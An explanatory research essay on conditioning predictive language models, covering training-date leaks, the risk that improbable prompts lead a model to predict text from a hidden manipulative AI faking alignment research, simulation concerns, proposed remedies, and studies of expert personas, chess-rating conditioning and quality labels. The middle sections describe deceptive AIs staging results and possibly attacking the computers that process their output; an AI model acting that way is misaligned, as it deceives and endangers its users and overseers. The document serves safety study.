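Even careful projects get dates wrong. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their 1913 model to library records that give the year a journal began instead of the year of each volume. These errors let text about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through a filter meant to exclude text written after 1913. Online news has a similar problem, since publishers update articles without changing the date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) avoids this by using fixed monthly snapshots of the news.

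These errors put new text under old dates, which weakens any label. Future dates pose a further problem because no genuine text can be dated later than its collection. Any such labels in the training data are therefore mistakes, and the model may learn to treat future dates as signs of an error. If there are none, its response to a label from 2050 depends entirely on how it generalizes from earlier years. The fine-tuned model that named the year 2223 but kept the grammar of 2023 suggests that this generalization may be superficial, but the evidence is weak because that model's fine-tuning used a single year and its original training had no such labels.

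Developers could also make a condition more plausible to the model by removing the evidence against it from the training data. The historical models are an extreme version of this, and their leaks show how hard it is to remove a subject completely. The model might also learn to predict the filter, and treat the missing subject as something its developers left out.

### Training in time order

Developers could also train a model on texts in the order people wrote them. The model would always be predicting texts written later than those it had trained on, so a request about next month would resemble its usual task.

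The model may learn to predict only the near future, because when the data are continuous, the next text usually comes from minutes or days later. Developers could skip ahead by years, but they would have few examples, since 25 years of web text contain only five separate five-year gaps. Hubinger and colleagues hope that people could build on a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead, but they think it less likely that such a model would handle long horizons without further work.

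Some indirect evidence suggests that the order of training matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined two OLMo2 models that developers had pretrained in two stages, the second on text that implied a later current year. The present implied by the models' verb tenses moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Later training can therefore update a model's sense of the present, which prompts mostly failed to do. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether this update improves forecasts.

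If time-ordered training did work over decades, it would rule out a present-day writer posing as an author from 2050, but it would not solve Wentworth's problem, that the real author in 2050 may be an AI.

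## When does a rare condition point to an AI author?

An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that by 2022 such a game almost certainly came from a machine. Even if the moves so far were identical, an accurate predictor would continue the 1990 game as a grandmaster would and the 2022 game as a chess program would.

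AI had a large part in proving several famous open problems in 2026. Jermyn's 2022 prompt about Alice, who has solved 47 open problems, already allowed for her being an AI. Training data that covers 2026 provides much stronger evidence that she is an AI or a person working with one.

A rare text points to an AI author when AI systems produce such texts more often than people do, however rare the texts are overall. If people publish one proof of a certain kind per decade and AI systems publish ten a year, the odds are 100 to 1 that an AI wrote any given one.

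An AI author can be harmless. If Claude wrote the first half of a proof, an accurate continuation is the second half. Hubinger and colleagues worry about misaligned AIs that try to influence their readers. For example, people are very unlikely to solve the alignment problem within a year, so if a user asks for a full solution dated a year from now, the model may infer that a deceptive AI published it to manipulate readers (the manipulative-AI hypothesis). The model may then output its best guess at that AI's text.

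A model can predict text by such an AI even if its training data contains none. It only has to assign some probability to such an AI existing, and conditions that people rarely meet raise that probability. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes, however, that a weak model would imitate a superintelligence badly.

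### Do models notice AI authors?

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote an article called "The future of AI" that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author right after the title, the model gave the name Sophia. The generated prose may have made the model more likely to predict an AI author. But a byline at the end of an article might also suggest one, and later training may have taught the model to identify as an AI.

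The evidence that models can recognize AI writing is now much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a set of 860 documents and asked whether a person or an AI had written the prose, and which had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time on prose and 54% on ideas, which is close to guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time on prose and 97% on ideas.

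The leading models seem to rely on the writing more than on dates. When the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three of these models each changed at most four verdicts on prose and four on ideas, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. A user who wants a human author would instead change the years to one before language models existed, which might work better. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because a date in it was too early for AI. On AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy on prose fell from 80% to 35% when it made this argument.

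A model can also hold information about the author without using it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six small open-weight base models and their further-trained versions on German texts. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations separated human from AI writing well, as did classifiers that only counted words. But the models' own answers were often no better than chance, and some models rated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16. The base models shifted their odds by less than that, and most of the further-trained models shifted theirs by more.

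In both studies, models were asked who wrote a text. Neither study tested whether a model that infers an AI author then writes as that AI would, which the manipulative-AI hypothesis also requires.

### The odds of a hidden AI

james.lucassen and evhub (2022), in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, work out how quickly a rare condition shifts a perfect predictor toward this hypothesis (evhub is Evan Hubinger). They call an imagined world natural if it contains no manipulative AI. Let n be the probability that the model gives to a natural world before the user imposes any condition, and let c be the chance that the condition comes true in a natural world.

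One argument for suspecting an AI author assumes that a manipulative AI knows people query predictive models and wants to influence them. It also assumes that the AI can anticipate what they will ask for and arrange events to match with near certainty. The AI might do this because it suspects it is inside a prediction. An AI that controls a whole world would lose little by having humans carry out a thousand years of fake alignment research in case someone in another world reads the results.

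Natural worlds that meet the condition have a total probability of n × c. Manipulated worlds have a probability of 1 − n, and all of them meet it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(natural | condition) = nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to there being no manipulative AI, so n = 0.99. If the condition has a 1% chance of arising naturally, the probability of a natural explanation is 0.0099/0.0199, or about 50%. If the condition has a 0.1% chance, that probability falls to about 9%. For a 20-bit condition, it is about 0.01%.

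This limits how improbable a safe condition can be. The two explanations are equally likely when c = (1 − n)/n, which for n = 0.99 is 1 in 99, or 6.6 bits. If the condition is any rarer, manipulation is the more likely explanation. For a 20-bit condition, the odds are even only if the model gives a manipulative AI a prior probability of about one in a million, and a natural explanation is 99% likely only if that prior is about one in 100 million. Hubinger and colleagues think the prior could be quite high by the time anyone builds such a capable predictor, if only because of the model's uncertainty about what other AI companies have built.

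How low people should be willing to go depends on their alternatives. If some other strategy succeeds with probability s, james.lucassen and evhub advise against any condition with

c < (1 − n)/n × s/(1 − s)

With n = 0.99, the limit is again 1 in 99 if the alternative works half the time, and 1 in 891 if it works one time in ten. People with worse alternatives can therefore justify rarer conditions, but according to the post, approaching this limit would require extraordinary confidence in their estimates.

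Another alternative is to carry out the plan in the real world, where it succeeds with probability c. By the formula, asking the model to imagine the plan's success is better whenever n > 1/(2 − c). For an unlikely plan, this threshold is slightly above one half. With n = 0.99, a plan that would work 1% of the time in reality has about a 50% chance of giving a natural result when the model imagines its success.

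That comparison overrates the model because it treats every natural result as a real solution. Fiction and typed prompts are also natural explanations, and they would protect the user from the AI without providing a solution. The post also doesn't measure n for any real model.

### Would the AI match the condition?

In a comment on the post, Jermyn pointed out how much depends on the AI matching any condition with certainty. If it matches with probability m, the formula becomes

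P(natural | condition) = nc / [nc + (1 − n)m]

The table shows the result for n = 0.99.

| Chance of the condition arising naturally | Natural explanation if m = 1 | Natural explanation if m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

When m equals c, the condition is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at its starting value of 99%. The floor falls in proportion to m, as Hubinger and colleagues also note.

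Jermyn suggested making m small on purpose. A user could prepare ten useful conditions and pick one at random, so the AI could guess the right one at most a tenth of the time.

Lucassen replied with an example in which four mutually exclusive events would each help equally and each have a 1 in 8 chance of happening naturally. The user picks one at random, and the AI guesses it a quarter of the time. The chosen event is then twice as likely to occur in a manipulated world as in a natural one. But the user could instead have conditioned on any one of the four happening, which has a 50% chance naturally. A manipulative AI would certainly arrange that, so this would also shift the odds by a factor of two. Picking at random is therefore equivalent to imposing a weaker condition. Jermyn agreed, and concluded that a user should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose. Lucassen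 wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on the idea, since more complicated cases might work differently.

This doesn't justify assuming that m is near 1. An AI could fail to match a condition because it doesn't care about readers outside its world or doesn't know what they want. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs might not care about fooling anyone, though some would. If one in ten malign AIs cares, and those that care guess correctly one time in ten, m is 0.01.

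The matching probability also depends on the condition. A manipulative AI would be an obvious candidate to stage an announcement that someone has solved alignment. The announcement's exact wording is also very improbable, but the AI would be unlikely to choose the same words, so the wording lowers c and m by similar factors and mostly cancels out. Only the improbability that an AI would remove counts toward the floor. This is another reason a long prompt can have hundreds of bits of improbability without suggesting manipulation.

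### Other ways the world could differ

Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that a model will infer harmless differences in the imagined world, such as a longer history of alignment research, instead of impossibly fast progress by today's researchers or a hidden AI author. These differences would limit how improbable the condition is and how strange the predictions become.

In the formula, c includes every natural way the condition could be met. Suppose today's researchers have a one-in-a-million chance of publishing a solution this year, but one natural world in 1,000 has a field that is decades ahead, and a solution appears in a tenth of those worlds. Then c is about one in 10,000, and the probability of a natural explanation rises from 0.01% to about 1%, which is still far below the floor. Harmless differences like this one would have to be much more common to make the request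 safe, and a model with detailed knowledge of the present can give them less probability.

Readers of *Conditioning Generative Models* disagreed about what else a model would infer about a world that meets a rare condition. One thought that a world without computer simulations was more likely to contain a scheming AI than a religion that distrusts computers. The AI would have taken over and be putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" to get itself copied. This reader had in mind a predictor that favors short explanations. Jermyn answered that a language model's prior comes from its training data, and asked why a scheming AI would be more likely than people who simply did something odd. Neither had evidence about real models, and the answer could differ between conditions.

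### Short horizons and worlds with few chips

One remedy is to ask only about the near future, before anyone is likely to have built a dangerous AI, though people are also less likely to have solved a hard problem by then.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that a manipulative AI exists today and adds two percentage points for each year ahead. Suppose also that without such an AI, people would have a 0.1% chance of solving the problem within one year, 5% within five, 15% within ten and 30% within twenty. If the AI would always fake a solution, the probability that a solution came from people is 3% after one year, 29% after five, 36% after ten and 30% after twenty. Of these horizons, ten years is best, but even then a solution is more likely to be fake. Asking what researchers will have written by next year, without requiring a solution, has a 97% chance of avoiding a manipulative AI but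 yields ordinary research.

Another remedy is to condition on an event that slows AI development, which gives people more time to work. Hubinger and colleagues mention a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a rise in the price of computing and a loss of interest in AI. In the same example, suppose the model gives a 10% chance to an event that stops all AI development for twenty years but doesn't affect alignment research. The chance that the event happens and people then find a solution is 3%, and the only remaining alternative is the 1% chance that a manipulative AI already exists. The probability of a natural explanation therefore rises from 30% to 75%.

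If the model gives the disaster less than about a 1.5% chance, adding it to the condition makes an AI author more likely than asking about the same twenty years without it. And no future event can rule out an AI that already exists, since that AI could also fake the reports of the disaster.

Whether a rare condition points to an AI author depends on the model's own estimate of these chances. A model that predicts international politics better than its users may assign a much lower probability to nuclear war than they do, so a condition that seems mild to them could point to manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues think users could find out in advance what probabilities the model assigns to future events. This is harder for conditions on an imagined present.

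### Training on the past

The floor depends on the probability the model assigns to a manipulative AI already existing, so developers could train a model only on text written before such an AI was plausible. If this lowered the probability from 1% to one in a million, a condition with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring naturally would have a natural explanation 99% of the time. The user would use the model to predict events only up to the actual present.

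Several groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff date, for other purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models for Polish text from before 1918, lists some of these projects. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by that year, to keep knowledge of later events out of forecasts. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. These projects show that such training is possible, but they don't test whether the models attribute surprising achievements to people.

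Old text is also scarce. Ranke-4B was trained on 80 billion tokens, and Luo and colleagues had 54 billion for their 1913 model, though they still found that the model understood language reasonably well. A cutoff around 2015 would leave much more text but exclude most of the research a user would want the model to build on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting large human-only datasets now so that they remain useful later.

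james.lucassen and evhub see one further advantage in an early cutoff, which is hindsight. Suppose researchers chose between two approaches five years ago, more or less by accident, and now know that the other would have worked. They could train a model on text from before that choice and condition on people having made it differently. That is a mild condition with a large effect.

One could instead train a model on all available text and prompt it with a past that didn't happen, as Jermyn did with a hypothetical ban on AI research in 2000. But the training data would then contradict the prompt, so the model may predict text from a work of fiction, or from a world where someone has tampered with the past.

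### Removing AI text

Developers could also keep recent text but remove anything AI systems wrote. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would know that AIs exist but never predict text by one, because its training data would contain none.

AI-text detection is now accurate enough to attempt this. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones in English. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate on prose, cost $27 per thousand documents, so checking a billion documents would cost $27 million.

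But missing even a few percent matters. If half the documents in a collection came from AI and the filter missed 3% of those, about 3% of the remaining documents would still be AI text. Hubinger and colleagues warn that any AI text that gets through teaches the model that AI authors are possible. Mixed authorship is harder to detect. On the smaller set of 860 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon recognized AI prose in 79% of the texts that AI had written or polished from human ideas, and AI ideas in 62% of the texts that people had written in their own words. The second figure matters because a manipulative AI could get people to write what it wants. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized AI ideas in 98% of those texts, but the writers weren't trying to hide where the ideas came from.

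These figures measure only detection, so we can't assume that a model trained on the remaining text would attribute new achievements to people. It could instead learn that AIs write a great deal and that someone removes their writing.

### Making AI authors less dangerous

If the model is going to predict an AI, a user could try to make that AI benign. For example, the user could write in the prompt that all major AI companies had agreed on a safer way of building their systems. Hubinger and colleagues object that people would have to know the safer method to describe it, and could then simply use it. They still recommend such details as a backup, in case a prompt meant to exclude AI authors fails. But the details make the condition less likely, which carries some risk.

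Training data can more directly change what a model expects from AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AIs increased misaligned behavior. This is the most direct experimental support for any of these remedies. But the study measured the models' own behavior, and a model could learn to behave well while still expecting a superintelligence in 2050 to deceive people.

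james.lucassen and evhub considered removing text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely, but expected the loss of data to make the model less capable.

### One request or several

Splitting a request into parts can help a great deal, because the improbability no longer builds up in a single world. If n = 0.99, a post by an alignment researcher that appears today with a 20-bit achievement has a natural explanation only 0.01% of the time. If the work instead divides into six independent parts, each with a one-in-ten chance of arising naturally, each separate request has a natural explanation 91% of the time, and all six do 56% of the time.

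The gain from asking for each step of a plan separately depends on the steps being hard. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers a plan with one easy step that works 90% of the time and one hard step that works 10% of the time. With n = 0.99, asking for both steps together gives a natural result 89.9% of the time, and asking separately gives one 89.8% of the time. With two hard steps that each work 10% of the time, asking separately raises the figure from 50% to 82%.

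These calculations treat each request as a separate draw with its own risk. If the model assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to a manipulative AI existing, then either all the requests are safe or none are, and repeating them adds no danger. According to the post, a manipulative AI could keep this probability between 0 and 1 by avoiding leaving traces on the internet. Some draws would then come from worlds with the AI and some from worlds without it, so a user who made many requests would probably encounter it eventually.

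Comparing several outputs and taking the majority answer could reduce this risk. But Hubinger and colleagues note that this works only if a single manipulative output does no harm, which may not be true if the output could attack the computer that processes it.

Splitting also only works for research whose parts don't depend on each other. Much research builds on earlier results, and the obvious way to get more of it is to ask for a year's work, add the result to the prompt as if it existed today, and ask for another year's. Each addition makes the prompt harder to explain naturally, because a year's worth of finished research is very unlikely to appear overnight. Suppose the natural chance of this is 1 in 100 for one year's work, and 100 times lower for each additional year's. With n = 0.99, the first request has a natural explanation 99% of the time, because it imposes no condition. The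 second has one 50% of the time, the third about 1%, and the fourth about 0.01%.

At some point the model would correctly infer that a predictive model had produced the research. Hubinger and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the predictive model most likely to have produced it might not be aligned.

The user could give the added research its intended dates, with the first result coming from next year and the second from the year after, so that no result appears suddenly. But this is the same as asking for one long prediction, and each added year gives a dangerous AI more time to emerge.

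Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking the model how best to condition it. People are more likely to make progress on that question than to solve alignment, so the condition is less rare. The user still needs some reason to believe that a person wrote the answer. With any of these remedies, the output is still limited to what a group of people could achieve.

### Suspecting a simulation

A rare condition could also lead the model to infer that its data comes from a simulation whose operator can make anything happen. For example, the operator could easily arrange a lucky result from a random number generator. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a future AI could run many such simulations to influence the model's predictions. The probability the model assigns to being in a simulation sets a second floor. A prompt can't lower this floor, because anything it describes could also happen in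 a simulation, and an earlier training cutoff can't lower it either.

james.lucassen and evhub simply assume that their model can't consider this possibility. A real model might ignore it because it doesn't improve predictions during training, but a model that searches very broadly for explanations of its data might not. Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling it out would probably require examining the model's internal workings.

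## Does asking for an expert or superhuman author improve the output?

Users often ask for a better author by writing a sentence such as "You are an expert in algebra" above an algebra problem. Because the problem has a known answer, researchers can measure whether the sentence helps. Experts write much of the text about algebra, so an expert author is far less rare than Alice with her 47 solved problems. If asking for an expert doesn't improve the answers, asking for a superhuman author is unlikely to produce superhuman work.

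### Early results

Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public code, tended to match the quality of the code in its prompt. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems, with errors such as a count that is off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. It wrote worse code when the examples contained bugs than when they were correct, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did better with three correct examples than with none.

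*Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the result to unwanted imitation. In the training data, more bugs tend to follow buggy code, so an accurate predictor writes more bugs after buggy code. Larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but their advantage was smaller than after correct examples.

A bug in the prompt can also make the output worse without any imitation. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on half-written programs. A potential bug in the given half cut the share of problems solved in one try from 41.1–54.9%, depending on the model, to 0.5–3.1%. In 90% of cases the models' usual completions stayed the same, even though the program now needed a different ending. The Codex result is better evidence of imitation because its bugs were in separate, finished programs.

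The first encouraging results for named experts came from Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They gave the model Vicuna-13B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and asked which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert from another field. In a different test, ChatGPT described types of cars, and an image classifier used the descriptions to identify photographs. The classifier's accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

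Neither comparison shows that a persona improves on the model's normal performance. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that the study had no test without a persona. Its neutral condition used roles such as "average student", which could lower the score. The 20-year-old persona is not a car expert, and 54.9% may be close to ChatGPT's score without an assigned age.

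### Tests with a control

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing control, which was the question with no role. They tested 162 roles, including occupations and family members, on 2,410 MMLU questions, using nine instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. No role did significantly better than the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's field did slightly better than other roles.

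Accuracy would rise considerably if a user could pick the best role for each question, but the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for predicting that role often did no better than picking at random. Chance alone could produce this pattern. Someone who guesses 162 times at a question with four options will almost certainly be right at least once, but can't tell which guess was right without the answer key.

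Any change to a prompt's wording can also alter a model's answers, whether or not it names an expert. To measure this, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas. They all describe the same role, so differences between their results indicate how much variation comes from wording alone.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found more support for expert personas. They tested nine models with and without personas on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. In the best case, Llama-3.1-70B with an expert suited to each question, such as one in ancient history, improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with very narrow experts improved on 11% of the tasks and got worse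 on 22%.

Some of the gains may have come from hints in the personas. Another language model generated a suitable expert for each question, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". That phrase identifies the mathematics in the question, and it might help just as much without the word "expert". The fixed personas, such as "expert in math", contained no such hint, and their average effect was positive but not significant.

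The average effects were also small. Each step up in specialization added 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, each step up in education 0.7, and each step closer to the task's field 0.2. Giving the model an irrelevant detail, either a name or a favorite color, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the typical effect because it comes from the worst of 12 names or six colors, but names and colors also lowered accuracy on average.

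In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) looked for a pattern behind the mixed results by testing six models with personas of different lengths. The table shows accuracy on MMLU with an expert persona, and how often a model refused attempts to bypass its safety training when the prompt called it a safety monitor.

| Persona | MMLU accuracy | Attacks refused |
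|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| Shortest version | 68.0% | 62.1% |
| Longest version | 66.3% | 70.9% |

Longer personas changed behavior more but also harmed factual recall more. On open-ended tasks, which another model graded out of 10, expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think the gains come from format and tone, which models learn when trained to follow instructions. They also suggest that a persona pulls the model away from recalling facts, which fits the numbers, but they didn't test this directly.

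They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, R1. Any persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert did no better than a random one. The researchers attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger longer reasoning.

Expert personas also change open-ended answers in ways that a single score can hide. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compares prompts with and without roles on 1,140 questions and finds that answers show more expertise with roles but are less clear. Roles helped most with requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) uses personas that real users wrote, and checks answers for expert content and for unsupported details about the real world. The second check matters because made-up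 specifics can make an answer sound more expert.

Most of these models are small by late-2026 standards, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. Among the models tested, larger size didn't reliably help. Zheng and colleagues found that more roles hurt Llama-3-70B than hurt its smaller version. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from experts suited to each question, but not from fixed experts.

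### Asking for a chess rating

Researchers can measure chess skill precisely because players have ratings and engines can grade every move. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the available points.

Maia-2 predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) shows that requesting a higher rating smoothly improves the model's moves in the same positions and makes it blunder less often. The model learned how players at each level differ because every training game came with ratings, whereas a sentence about expertise does not accompany every text a language model trains on.

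In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined whether a low rating removes Maia-2's chess knowledge or only changes how the model uses it. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy on average. This accuracy barely changed with the requested rating, so the information was still present when the model played badly.

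They then retrained only the final layer, which uses the activations to choose a move. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% for ratings of 1800 to 1999. So the model had far more unused ability at low ratings than at high ones. The method couldn't have revealed much more at high ratings, since the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 already solved at its highest rating and trained the new layer to copy those moves.

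### Better play from weaker players

A model can also play better than the people it learned from without being asked to play like a strong player. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The game records contained no ratings. Each model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength. When the researchers set the temperature close to zero, so that the model nearly always chose its most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model didn't improve on its training data.

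Suppose ten weak players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six each make a different mistake. A model that predicts these players accurately gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, the same rate as the players. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the chance of the best move to 0.16/0.22, or 73%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the best move.

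Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, in which every player is equally likely to have made any given move, the model can't beat the best player at normal temperature, because its average result is the average of the players' results. At low temperature it can beat the best player, provided the most popular move is better on average than that player's choices. This can happen even with a single player who makes random mistakes, or with several who each play well in different kinds of positions.

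But if six of the ten players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it almost every time at low temperature. Lowering the temperature removes only mistakes that vary from player to player.

The measured gains came mostly from a small number of positions, but avoiding a few serious blunders can decide a game. For the chess model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature to near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

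Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its players' mistakes varied less. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 may lack ideas that a stronger player has, and taking a vote among such players wouldn't add those ideas. Moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher cutoffs. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because there were just three cutoffs and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

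Lowering the temperature improves quality at the expense of fidelity. An accurate prediction of weak players includes their blunders, and the low-temperature model plays like none of them. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising. It distinguishes denoising from skill selection, which draws on different experts for different questions, and from skill generalization, which goes beyond what any of them could do alone and is what a superhuman author would need.

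### Ratings above the training data

Maia-2 puts all players rated 2000 or more into one category, so a user can't ask it for a rating of 2800. Allie, another model of human play, accepts any number. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained it on 91 million games with one learned vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000. It represents a rating k by mixing them:

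vector for k = γ × weak vector + (1 − γ) × strong vector, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500

For a rating of 2500, γ is 0.2, so the mix is 20% weak and 80% strong. For 3500, the formula gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. But training only used mixtures between the two ends, so the data doesn't determine how the network should respond to this vector. It might play slightly better, the same or much worse. Return-conditioned agents have the same problem when given a target score that doesn't appear in their training data.

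Even within the range, the label alone wasn't enough for strong play. With search, Allie came within 49 points, on average, of the strength of human opponents rated 1000 to 2600, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 57%. It tried about 50 continuations per move and evaluated them using its own estimates of who would win. Without search, it matched players rated 2500 much less well. Predicting a grandmaster's move can require some of the calculation the grandmaster did, which the rating doesn't supply.

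Training on different data can produce stronger play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a rating of 2895 in fast games against people for a network that didn't search during play. The network learned from a strong engine's evaluations of positions instead of from human moves. It had 270 million parameters, fewer than Allie's 355 million, so size alone doesn't explain Allie's difficulty without search.

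A language model trained on chess game records may treat a rating of 3500 as evidence of an AI author, because chess engines have such ratings and people don't. The model may still be unable to play like an engine.

### Getting more from a language model at chess

General language models can have abilities that an ordinary request fails to bring out. ChatGPT was known for making illegal chess moves, but *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that the model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays legal chess at a rating of about 1800 to 2000 when prompted correctly. In a comparison with Allie, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was given the game so far in the standard notation for chess records and predicted human players' moves 53.7% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Allie.

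That prompt works by looking like a real document, so it doesn't have to tell the model that it is a grandmaster. The next entry in a game record is also usually a sensible move, whereas a conversation about chess may contain very few moves. But the model still has to have learned from good games. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's pretraining data included only chess games by players rated 1800 or higher. This filtering makes strong play typical, so users don't have to ask for it.

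### Labeling quality during training

Developers can label training data by quality so that a model learns what a quality label in its prompt means. The researchers who tested Codex proposed doing this with code and then asking for the high-quality label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried this with scores from an automatic judge. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that they placed a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, they started with the good marker and prevented the model from producing the bad one.

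Korbak and colleagues compared five training methods on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information and following a Python style guide. Labeling gave the best trade-off between good behavior and general ability. It worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and did about as well on other tasks as ordinary pretraining.

These results show that a model can learn to follow a quality label, but the tasks required little skill. Plenty of training text is inoffensive or tidy, so the "good" label describes something common. The label also covers everything above the threshold, so the model learns to produce typical good text instead of the best. Human writing would provide no examples for a label that marks superhuman work.

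Later studies tested whether labels help a model learn faster. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that placing each document's web address before its text let a model reach the same performance with up to 33% less training. Prompting the trained model with a suitable address also improved its results on some tasks. An address can indicate quality because a site's authors tend to be similar.

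Findings on explicit quality scores depend on how detailed the scores are. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that finely graded scores did help. Training on 60 billion tokens with detailed labels matched the results of training on 100 billion without them, while coarse labels had no such effect. These studies measured training speed, not the effect of asking for a higher score. If the pattern also holds for requests, a two-way label such as "good" or "bad" may discard distinctions that a user would want.

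Labels can also make a model worse at judging authors from their writing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial languages in which a hidden type determined each text's grammar. Models trained with the type written at the top of each text predicted well when given that label. Without it, they were worse than models trained without labels at inferring the type from a short prompt, though a long enough prompt removed the disadvantage. A model that learned quality from labels might therefore rely on them and respond less to a page of excellent work that has no label.

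Some large recent models train on labeled text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes starting each training text with a string that gives the text's content type, language, domain and source. A user could in principle use this string to request a book or paper instead of a web page, but none of the listed fields rates the author's ability.

### Why naming an expert might do nothing

A null result can mean that the model lacks the extra ability, that it already uses all its ability by default, or that the prompt is too weak as evidence that an expert is writing. In the first two cases, a better prompt won't improve an assistant's output. But in the second case, if later training made the assistant answer as well as it can, the base model should still write at many levels, and a better context should improve its output.

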